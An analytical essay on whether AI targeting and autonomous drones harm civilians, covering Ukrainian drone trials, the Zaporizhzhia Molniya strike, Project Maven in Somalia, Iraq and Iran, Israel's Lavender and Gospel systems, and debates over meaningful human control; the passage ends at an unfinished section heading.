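The United States is reorganising its forces to use more drones. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to send President Trump their choice of commander by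 7 January and to have the command working by 1 October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, although according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The approved mission statement includes the phrases "scalable, cost-effective" unmanned systems and "winning the cost exchange", but doesn't mention how well those systems should tell targets apart.

Most drones on the battlefield in Ukraine are still semi-autonomous. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly operate there within a few years, and worries that battlefield incentives will push humans out of targeting decisions.

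### What the hit rates measure

CSIS reports that AI guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so an army might use one or two drones on a target instead of eight or nine. These are informed estimates, not test results, because CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell the equipment. The definition of a hit is also loose, since Ukrainian forces expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius" and not on a particular point of the vehicle.

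In September 2026 Brave1 and the armaments directorate of Ukraine's defence ministry tested guidance modules from seven companies on the same course. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving ground target from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot kept their hands off the controls. Each company needed two hits in up to three attempts, and six of the seven passed.

Three attempts are too few to measure accuracy well. A module that hits half the time would have an even chance of passing, and one that hits 70% of the time would fail about one trial in five. The trial was a reasonable way to decide what to buy, but it did not test whether the drones could tell targets from civilians, because the target was the only thing they were supposed to chase.

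These results therefore measure aim. That is the right measure for a drone with target lock, because a person has chosen the target, and better aim probably spares bystanders whom a stray drone might have hit. For a searching drone, better aim can increase the harm to civilians. Suppose that drones mistake 49 civilian vehicles for military ones and attack them all. They would strike about seven at a hit rate of 15% and about 37 at a hit rate of 75%.

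### The same software in two places

The same target-recognition software can be excellent on one road and dangerous on another. In an invented example, the software catches 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones as military. An army first uses it near the front, where half of the 1,000 vehicles on the roads are military, and then in a town where only one vehicle in 50 is.

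| | Near the front | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 500 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 500 | 980 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 27% |

The software is right about 450 of the 475 vehicles it flags as military near the front, and only 18 of the 67 it flags in the town. Its error rates are the same in both places, but civilian vehicles in the town are so much more common than military ones that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber all the military vehicles there. Statisticians call this the base-rate effect.

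Those who blame how a weapon is used will say that the commander caused the harm by sending the drone to the town. The software performed as tested, and anyone who knew its error rate and the local traffic could have calculated the result beforehand. Schmitt makes the same argument about the desert, but without a calculation.

Those who blame the technology itself will point to how the drone identifies targets in flight. It scores each vehicle separately, so a farm lorry gets the same score in a market square as on a battlefield. A pilot who saw the stalls and shoppers would need much better evidence before deciding that the lorry was a rocket launcher. The drone can't make that adjustment unless somebody has programmed it to.

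Engineers could require a higher score before the drone attacks in a town. But they would have to cut the rate of wrong flags from 5% to about 0.1% for 95% of the flags there to be right while the drone still catches 18 of the 20 military vehicles. Raising the required score without improving the software would make the drone miss more real targets, which an army under pressure might not accept.

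The commander's calculation also needs two hard-to-get numbers: the mix of military and civilian traffic, which changes when families flee or a convoy drives into a village, and the rate at which civilian traffic is wrongly flagged. The 70% that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports for its recognition program corresponds to the 90% in the example. Without a figure corresponding to the 5%, nobody outside the ministry can say whether the program's flags would be right 95% of the time or 27%.

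### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a searching drone killing civilians involved a different kind of failure. On 6 July 2026 a small Molniya drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city close to the front line. It failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded against the wall. The blast killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Bubynets had tried to run as the drone came towards her, and died after an ambulance took her to hospital.

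Ukrainian specialists had seen such drones shortly before. According to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, wrote that a Molniya with only a camera and a computer had hit a Ukrainian site. Until then, he had seen that setup only on the V2U. Three days before the deaths, he warned that Russia had begun to use the new version on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia.

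*The New York Times* investigated the strike and published its findings in August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) both summarise them. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators who examined wreckage from the attacks found cameras and small civilian computers but no antennas for receiving a pilot's commands. One computer's unencrypted memory held pictures of the terrain for navigation, as well as code from which the investigators worked out what kinds of object the drone would attack, including propane tanks.

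Accounts differ on how much the software chose. According to Meduza and The Insider, operators directed the drone to a specific petrol station, and the software picked the final target during the approach, probably a propane tank. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the drone independently selected the station itself. An AI system wrote that summary from news reports and probably merged the operators' choice of station with the software's choice of target. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* gives a third description, of an autonomous Molniya that Ukrainians had recovered. That drone followed programmed waypoints and then searched for a target, which would leave the software far more to decide than which tank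 to hit.

Meduza's account of the strike is the most likely, because it is the most detailed and follows the investigators most closely, but it still involves some inference. *The Times* saw and photographed two unexploded drones, but its article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Mediafax describes a drone with a different make of computer, so Russia may be testing several versions with different abilities. Rzeczpospolita adds that a missing antenna alone would prove little, since a drone can follow a programmed route to a fixed point without one. Kateryna Bondar told *The Times* that, if the findings are confirmed, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Her own report in April had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, so there may have been earlier victims whom nobody could firmly link to the software's choice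 of target.

According to Meduza, people chose a place where civilians buy fuel and trained the software to look for tanks of gas. Nobody has suggested that the drone misidentified the station. Unless the station was serving the Russian army's enemies in a way that made it a lawful target, the worst decision was to attack it. People made that decision before launch, and a piloted drone could have carried it out just as well. This strongly supports the view that the danger lies in how the technology is used.

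The other side can answer that a pilot might have turned away after seeing the building or a young woman running. The drone had no link to a pilot, so nobody had that chance. But better software would not necessarily have helped, because a drone that flew around the building and found the propane might have killed more people than the one that crashed.

The case also bears on the distinction that the chair of the CCW's expert group drew between naming a specific group of targets and naming only a category. Here people seem to have done both, by choosing one station and a category of object within it. If the drone could attack only that station's tanks, it could choose a target only within a few metres. If it would have attacked any propane tank it met on the way, it was autonomous in the fullest sense. The code on the recovered computer might show which was the case.

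### Camouflage, decoys and unfamiliar ground

Rzeczpospolita reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have started to hang plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that drone software won't recognise their shape. Soldiers have long disguised military tanks in the same way, but the evidence on how well this works against AI is mixed. CSIS reports that recognition software can identify targets despite camouflage and decoys that deceive the human eye, but the same study lists camouflaged targets, fast-moving targets and bad weather among the problems that have slowed the technology down.

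Both findings can be true, because a model handles camouflage and decoys best when they resemble those in its training images. Once the enemy changes its nets or builds a new kind of dummy, the model has to be retrained on new images. Ukrainian companies therefore train small models on small sets of images, which they can update quickly, though a small set may cover fewer seasons and landscapes.

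Camouflage mostly makes drones overlook targets, and decoys waste drones. Neither directly harms civilians, but correcting for them may. If engineers lower the confidence score required to flag a target so that the drone detects half-hidden tanks, it will also flag more tractors. If soldiers disguise army lorries as delivery vans and engineers add those pictures to the training set, the next version will be more likely to flag real delivery vans. A pilot can also mistake a disguised lorry for a van, but can watch who gets out of it.

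UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who says that the software finds the object that most closely matches a stored image and heads towards it. This is safe only if the match must also meet a strict minimum level of similarity. Otherwise, a drone searching for a tank will attack whatever looks most like one, even when no tank is around.

Over unfamiliar ground, a drone may recognise objects less well, particularly if engineers trained it on artificial images. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, believes that the Russian system learned to follow its targets in virtual reality. A drone without satellite navigation may also get lost, because it finds its position by comparing the ground with stored images, and snow or shelling changes how the ground looks. Another expert told UNN that on a 200-kilometre flight, an error along the way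 could lead a drone to endanger civilians or its own side.

Navigation errors can endanger civilians even when a commander chooses a drone's location to protect them. The commander may correctly calculate that 95% of flags on the road are right and send the drone there, but a navigation error may still take it over the town.

### People whose status a camera can't see

Recognising a person says even less about whether the target is lawful than recognising a vehicle does, because people can gain or lose legal protection within seconds, as the ICRC warns. A soldier too badly wounded to fight is protected, but he can look much like a sniper if he is lying still in a ditch. A soldier who has left his uniform behind to desert can look like a farmer. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as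 an operator does.

In Ukraine this matters daily, because a soldier may have only a drone to surrender to. CSIS opens its study with a Russian prisoner who says he saw only drones until he surrendered. A pilot who is watching can respond to raised hands. With target lock, the pilot can do so until the link fails in the last seconds. A drone that searches for targets without a link has no pilot at any stage, so it can respond to the gesture only if engineers have trained its software to recognise it.

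In 24ur's *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner repeats the objection that machines lack mercy. The article notes that a pilot can hesitate even from far away. But pilots can also see that people are civilians and attack them anyway. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had used piloted drones to attack civilians deliberately in and around Kherson.

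Bystanders are a separate problem because, as 24ur explains, the software reacts when it finds the pattern it was trained on, regardless of who is nearby. Software that recognised propane tanks perfectly would still not detect the people at the pumps. According to Rzeczpospolita, supporters of autonomy reply that a drone can reassess the scene until just before impact, while a shell can't change course once fired. That is an advantage if the drone also has software that detects people and a rule to break off when it finds them. The drone in Zaporizhzhia evidently had no such rule, or the rule failed.

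### Tests that would settle the dispute

The most useful missing number is how often a searching drone flags civilian vehicles as targets in the kind of place where an army plans to use it. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to film about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without the drone flagging any. Repeated pictures of the same few vehicles would not be enough, because a lorry that looks like a launcher in one frame will look like one in the next.

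Testers should then repeat the exercise in snow, in towns that the engineers have never seen and against fresh camouflage. If the error rate stays near 5% everywhere, a commander can work out the risk from the local traffic, and one who sends the drone into a town anyway deserves the blame. If it jumps from 5% to 20% whenever the season changes or the enemy buys new camouflage nets, even a careful commander can't foresee the harm, and the danger lies in the current technology.

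Pilots should judge the same scenes as the drones, using video degraded by jamming, because a perfect picture would overstate their accuracy in combat. Actors could play soldiers who surrender or lie wounded, and the testers should count how often each pilot and each drone would have attacked them.

Combat records would be better, but a drone without a link sends nothing back and usually destroys itself. To get these records, armies would have to send a second drone to film a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody has complained about. Before that, Brave1 could put a bus and a man with raised hands on its test course and fail any drone that attacks either one while searching for targets.

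## Has AI-assisted targeting reduced civilian harm?

Decision-support software changes which targets officers see, how many they can handle and how fast, but it doesn't fire weapons, so its effect on civilians also depends on the officers' orders and rules. Supporters argue that better information spares civilians, but the public record from Somalia, Iraq, Iran and Gaza contains no good evidence that it has. The record doesn't prove that the software caused extra deaths either, because armies rarely disclose which strikes relied on it and often loosened their rules or sped up their campaigns around the time they used it.

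### How Maven produces a target

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two products of Project Maven. The first is a set of computer-vision algorithms that the military runs on incoming footage to detect objects such as vehicles. Contractors trained these algorithms on large amounts of drone video and other imagery. The second, Palantir's Maven Smart System, shows the detections on one screen with radar, intercepted signals and other intelligence. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

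According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the platform then classifies the target, recommends a weapon and generates a strike package, the plan for the attack. Albergotti reports that it can also suggest how much fuel the mission needs. Palantir built the platform on Gotham, which police forces and private companies also use.

A language model handles the text. Albergotti's sources describe Anthropic's Claude as a tool for scanning and summarising documents, while Military Times reports that it also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Both accounts date from March 2026, before the Pentagon finished removing Claude. The difference matters for civilians because an officer who doubts a summary can open the original document, while a lawyer who receives a finished justification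 starts from the conclusion that the strike is lawful and has to notice what the draft leaves out.

Officials mostly praise Maven for its speed. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said in 2025 that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". He also said that a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), which reports both claims, adds that the number of users had more than quadrupled since early 2024. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, says that every American combatant command now uses the platform. These are all measures of output or adoption, and an army could improve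 on them while killing more civilians.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Maven was roughly 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Military Times repeats these figures and adds that Maven's score dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Manson's book, reports that the first models scored below 30% in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%.

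Recognition software has improved quickly since 2024, so the current version is probably better. Maven could have been useful even with the old figures, because a program that finds 60% of the vehicles in a thousand hours of video may still find more than an analyst who has time to watch ten hours. The figures again leave out the share of harmless objects that the software marks as military, which is needed to judge the risk to civilians.

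The accuracy of the software's confidence ratings also matters, because an officer who sees only a high rating has good reason to trust the result. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

Better detection can also endanger people directly. In October 2019, when American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, most of their surveillance was trained on the compound. By Shabibi's account, which draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving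 home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm.

The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The software could not establish who was inside, and the commander attacked without finding out. Without the detection, the three men would probably have driven on unnoticed.

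### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by American special forces. Colin Carroll, who led its integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that mistakes there carried lower operational risks, presumably meaning risks to the military.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years on either side of that date, using records from Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

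| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 reflect the larger number of strikes and about 19 reflect the higher toll per strike. The rise from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 is weak evidence of a change, because with so few strikes, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in four if nothing had changed.

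These figures count against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, since a large improvement should have lowered the rate. They don't show that Maven made strikes more dangerous, because the rules had changed too. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. The Intercept (2020) reported that this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. Donald Bolduc, who commanded American special operations in Africa at the time, said the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

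The timing allows a partial test, because American forces in Somalia had the looser rules but not Maven from March to December 2017. Amnesty International documented a strike on 12 November that killed three civilian men who had gone to irrigate their fields. Maven can't have contributed to that strike, and The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty blamed such incidents on the broader mandate. Shabibi's comparison puts those nine months in the "before" period, which therefore mixes strikes under both sets of rules. It would be more informative to split the four years into three periods, divided at March and December 2017. If the toll per strike jumped in March and stayed level after December, the rules would be the more likely cause, while a jump only after December would suggest Maven.

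The increase in strikes is harder to attribute to either looser rules or Maven. Looser rules allow more strikes, but Maven's developers meant it to find more targets faster, so it may also have contributed.

The casualty records are another weakness. According to The Intercept (2019), an American military document suggests that US Africa Command may have classified every military-aged man it killed as a combatant. In 2018 the command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and judged two credible. The United States has confirmed five civilian deaths there since 2007, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167. Shabibi's comparison counts at least 104 deaths in four of those years, which is more than the low end of Airwars' estimate for the whole campaign. It probably includes reports that Airwars considers less certain, or Airwars has since revised its records.

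Evidence from later years gives some further support to the explanation based on rules. An investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, summarised in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders are allowed to accept. The worst ratio, 2.3 civilians killed for every combatant, came in the first months of Trump's second term, just after Hegseth had given commanders more freedom to order strikes outside war zones. But Maven was spreading through the military in the same period, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the looser rules.

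Nobody can extend the Somali comparison to the present with official figures, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates in spring 2025. Strike counts are still available. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that the United States carried out 124 strikes there in 2025, nearly double the previous record. DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) gives the official count for 2026 up to the end of November. To isolate the effect of the software, investigators would have to know which strikes began with a Maven detection and compare them with other strikes in the same months, under the same rules.

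### A death in Iraq

Even for a single strike, the military may be unable to tell whether it used AI. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away.

That month, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, and sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence. Airwars and *The Independent* worked out that al-Rawi was the victim and asked whether AI had caused the error. A Centcom spokesperson replied that there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting, but added that Centcom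 had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The lack of any indication means little if nobody recorded which strikes used AI.

If Moore's description covers this strike, al-Rawi may be the first civilian whom any military has admitted killing with the help of AI. Even so, the software may not have made a mistake. The car may have been a lawful target that the software correctly found. In that case, the failure was that nobody saw the young man beside it, or that somebody saw him and accepted the risk. To determine what happened, investigators would need to know who or what was in the car, whether a Maven detection had put it on the list, and how many civilians the planners expected nearby.

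Airwars has read hundreds of the Pentagon's civilian-casualty reviews and found none that examined the technology used in choosing the target. In an investigation published by The Intercept (2023), for instance, the Pentagon examined a drone strike that killed a woman and a child in Somalia in April 2018, four months after Maven's arrival. Reviews like this would be the natural place to record whether an AI system's detection had led to the attack.

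Keeping such a record should not be difficult. Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with AI. If officers copied that label into the file for each strike, Centcom could answer the al-Rawi family's question.

### The school in Minab

The war in Iran was Maven's largest test. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, on 28 February 2026. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, puts the total at 13,500 strikes and reports that Maven supported almost all of them. This leaves hardly any strikes without Maven for comparison, so most of the argument about AI and civilians has concerned one target.

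Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on the first day. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. In April the local prosecutor corrected an earlier total of 168 deaths to 156, so state media may have mistaken the old total for the number of children. Airwars (2026) has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The 157 is the most reliable minimum because researchers checked the names against independent sources.

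Albergotti's sources blamed analysts for missing the changes at the site, which had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Later reporting shows that at least one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main American target database, which still listed the site as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that the database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Maven processed the outdated entry along with the other candidates and recommended the site as a target for the first day.

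Who or what failed is still in dispute. Many people blame the humans. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company but has no inside knowledge of the strike, told Military Times that the missiles almost certainly flew to coordinates that people had supplied, so the AI was not the main problem. Palantir argues that it is not responsible for the underlying data. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises stronger evidence of human error, which CNN found in July. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts that old intelligence needed checking, and senior commanders set them aside. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. If CNN's account is right, people overrode a correct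 warning from the software.

Albergotti goes further, suggesting that AI would probably have caught the error because it can read far more than a team of analysts can. The school appeared even in Iranian business listings. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already found some anomalies. Such checks could well save lives, but a human analyst had caught this error seven years earlier, and the warning did not lead to a correction. Another alert would have helped only if commanders had acted on it, and according to CNN, they were ignoring the alerts they had.

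The third explanation, which officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave to the Los Angeles Times, is that the pace of the campaign left too little time for checking. The administration demanded an overwhelming attack, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. CNN's sources said that analysts updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites such as the compound came last. Hegseth had also cut Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and the team did not review the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and one might not have caught the mistake.

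The officials also said that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information. That is hard to reconcile with CNN's report that commanders knowingly set aside alerts. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the database but not on the screens of the staff who used Maven, or if different people made different mistakes. It matters which account is right. Discipline can address a commander's recklessness in dismissing a warning, but wrongly assuming that the software has checked the information is a hazard of normal use and could recur among staff under a careful commander.

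The pace explanation fits the most evidence, and it is compatible with blaming people. People ordered the pace, cut the staff and ignored the alerts, while Maven let so few people prepare so many targets. A slower campaign might still have hit the school. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list, so even a plan with only 200 targets could have included the compound, though officers would have had more time to notice the changes.

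Investigators would need the file on this target to separate the software's role from that of the orders. It should show when anyone last reviewed the entry, whether an alert appeared, who dismissed it and how long the final check took. It should also show whether Centcom carried out target vetting, an optional step that tests the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Centcom vetted this target. One file can't establish how often such errors occur, so investigators should also count the errors in a random sample of equally old entries, both from the rushed first days and from slower weeks.

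The Pentagon has much of this information but has not released it. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, 2026) reported that leaders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times) reported that the investigation was nearly complete, but that in October Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give a committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggests what members should ask officials about AI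 targeting and protecting civilians.

In September, United Nations investigators found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". They also found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. They did not need the file to reach these conclusions. The duty to verify falls on the attacker, so their judgement would stand whatever the software had displayed.

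### Gospel and Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli military has used AI to find targets on a larger scale and under looser rules. A system called the Gospel generates potential targets, mainly buildings, so quickly that Israeli officers compared it to a "mass assassination factory". Another system, Lavender, identifies people, and at one stage it had marked 37,000 as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas.

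The most detailed account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They said that the army's Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be a militant. Intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found that about 90% had links to Hamas, a rate the army considered good enough. In the first weeks of the war, the officers said, the army allowed strikes that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for a senior commander. Officers spent as little as 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

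The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts independently check whether each target is lawful. The two accounts differ partly in wording, because a database that combines evidence on each person and ranks the results could fit both descriptions. They clearly disagree about how much checking took place, which outsiders can't determine without the army's records.

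If the officers' figures are right, the number of civilian deaths the army permitted mattered more than the software's errors. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people means 3,700 were wrongly marked, which is a grave failure. But suppose the army carries out ten strikes on people Lavender has marked, one of whom is not a militant, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 51 civilians. Perfect software would have prevented one strike and saved six of them, while a rule that cut bystander deaths from five to two per strike would have saved 30 with the same software.

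This is good evidence that the danger lies in how armies use the technology. Manson makes a similar point in GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), noting that Israel accepted more civilian deaths per mid-ranking target than American military tradition allows. American officials told her that Israel had not broken the laws of war but was moving closer to autonomous processes than the United States ever had.

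But software and rules are linked, as both Manson and Drew Cukor, the marine colonel who ran Project Maven, acknowledge. Abraham's sources said that before the war the army had marked only senior commanders for bombing in their homes, because it considered the method especially brutal and wanted to keep attacks proportionate. At that time, intelligence staff could confirm each person by hand. When the army extended the policy to junior militants, it relied on Lavender, which could identify thousands of them with little effort. A rule that permits 15 civilian deaths for each junior militant does limited damage if analysts can find only a few dozen militants. With 37,000 names, the same rule permits more than half a million deaths, which is several times the number that even a ruthless army would be likely to cause, so in practice the rule no longer limited the total.

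Israel's own records could separate the effect of the software from the effect of the rules. For each strike, they would need to show whether Lavender or an analyst first proposed the target, how many civilian deaths the rules allowed that day and how many people died. Comparing strikes on Lavender's targets with strikes on analysts' targets under the same limit would show the software's effect on each strike. If the army tightened the limit while Lavender stayed the same, the change in deaths per strike would show the effect of the rules. Investigators would also have to count how many junior militants the army attacked before it had Lavender, because the software may have had its largest effect on the number of strikes.

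## Does human approval amount to control?

Armies that use AI to find targets usually defend the practice by saying that a person approves each strike. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told a Senate committee in spring 2026. Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (2026) that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

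Much of the disagreement between the two camps depends on whether human approval catches the software's mistakes. If it does, most of the remaining risk comes from officers who choose badly, and training and discipline can reduce it. If even conscientious officers mostly confirm what the screen shows them, some of the risk comes from the system itself.

### What control requires

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, and diplomats at the CCW took it up the following year. Liu and Xu note in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that the term still has no agreed definition and that the United States criticises it as subjective and vague. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko quotes a demanding list of requirements from the political theorist Elke Schwarz, under which users must know enough about the target,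 the system and the surroundings to make an informed decision. They also need training and time to intervene, and the system must be predictable and well tested. An officer could approve a strike even if none of these requirements were met.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a firmer basis by adapting an older theory of moral responsibility. Under that theory, people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines, tracking and tracing.

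Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people in charge of it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher because it is firing on soldiers, but also wants to spare a nearby village. A drone that breaks off its attack when people walk up to the launcher meets the condition in that respect, but one whose software assesses only the launcher does not, because it would attack in a crowded market as readily as in an empty field.

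Tracing requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own responsibility for its effects. An officer meets this condition if they know how often the software mistakes farm lorries for launchers, examine the evidence for the target in question and accept responsibility for the strike. The condition fails if the engineers know the error rate but have no say over strikes, while the officer who approves the strikes does not know it. Nobody then has both the knowledge and the responsibility, which is one way a responsibility gap can arise.

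On this theory, approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The drone that breaks off near people could meet both conditions without anyone approving the final attack, as long as whoever launched it understood it. A system could also fail both conditions even if an officer approved every target on a list.

The theory is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how many relevant facts a machine must respond to. A drone that avoids crowds but ignores a white flag responds to only some of them. Someone also has to decide whose reasons count. A system that responded perfectly to a commander who wanted to drive out the villagers would be under that commander's control, and that control would put the villagers in more danger.

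### Decisions made before the strike

A common objection to focusing on the approving officer is that other people have already made many of the important decisions, such as which training images to use, what score a match must reach, how many reviewers there are and how many civilian deaths the rules allow. If the officers' figures are right, commanders' limits mattered more in Gaza than Lavender's errors. The pace of the campaign left little time for checks before the strike on Minab. Britain's Ministry of Defence, quoted by Lushenko, says armies must consider human control across a system's full life.

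In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an error in a decision aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. An investigator who looked only at the crew's last decision would miss that practice. Final approval still matters because it is the last chance to notice what has changed since planning, such as a new wall around a school.

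Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose giving up the word "control". They argue that the word implies machines with little autonomy and a supervisor who micromanages them. Many Western armies already work by "mission command", in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. Under their proposal, an officer in charge of many drones would command them in the same way.

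The proposal draws attention to decisions made before launch and is realistic about how much one person can supervise. But mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant ordered to stop the rocket fire and spare the village will realise that a wedding party on the road changes the situation. A drone will respond to the wedding only if its designers built it to recognise such a change. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Where they can't, the commander would have to answer for choices that nobody could foresee, and the system would fail the tracing condition under either name.

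### Experiments on machine advice

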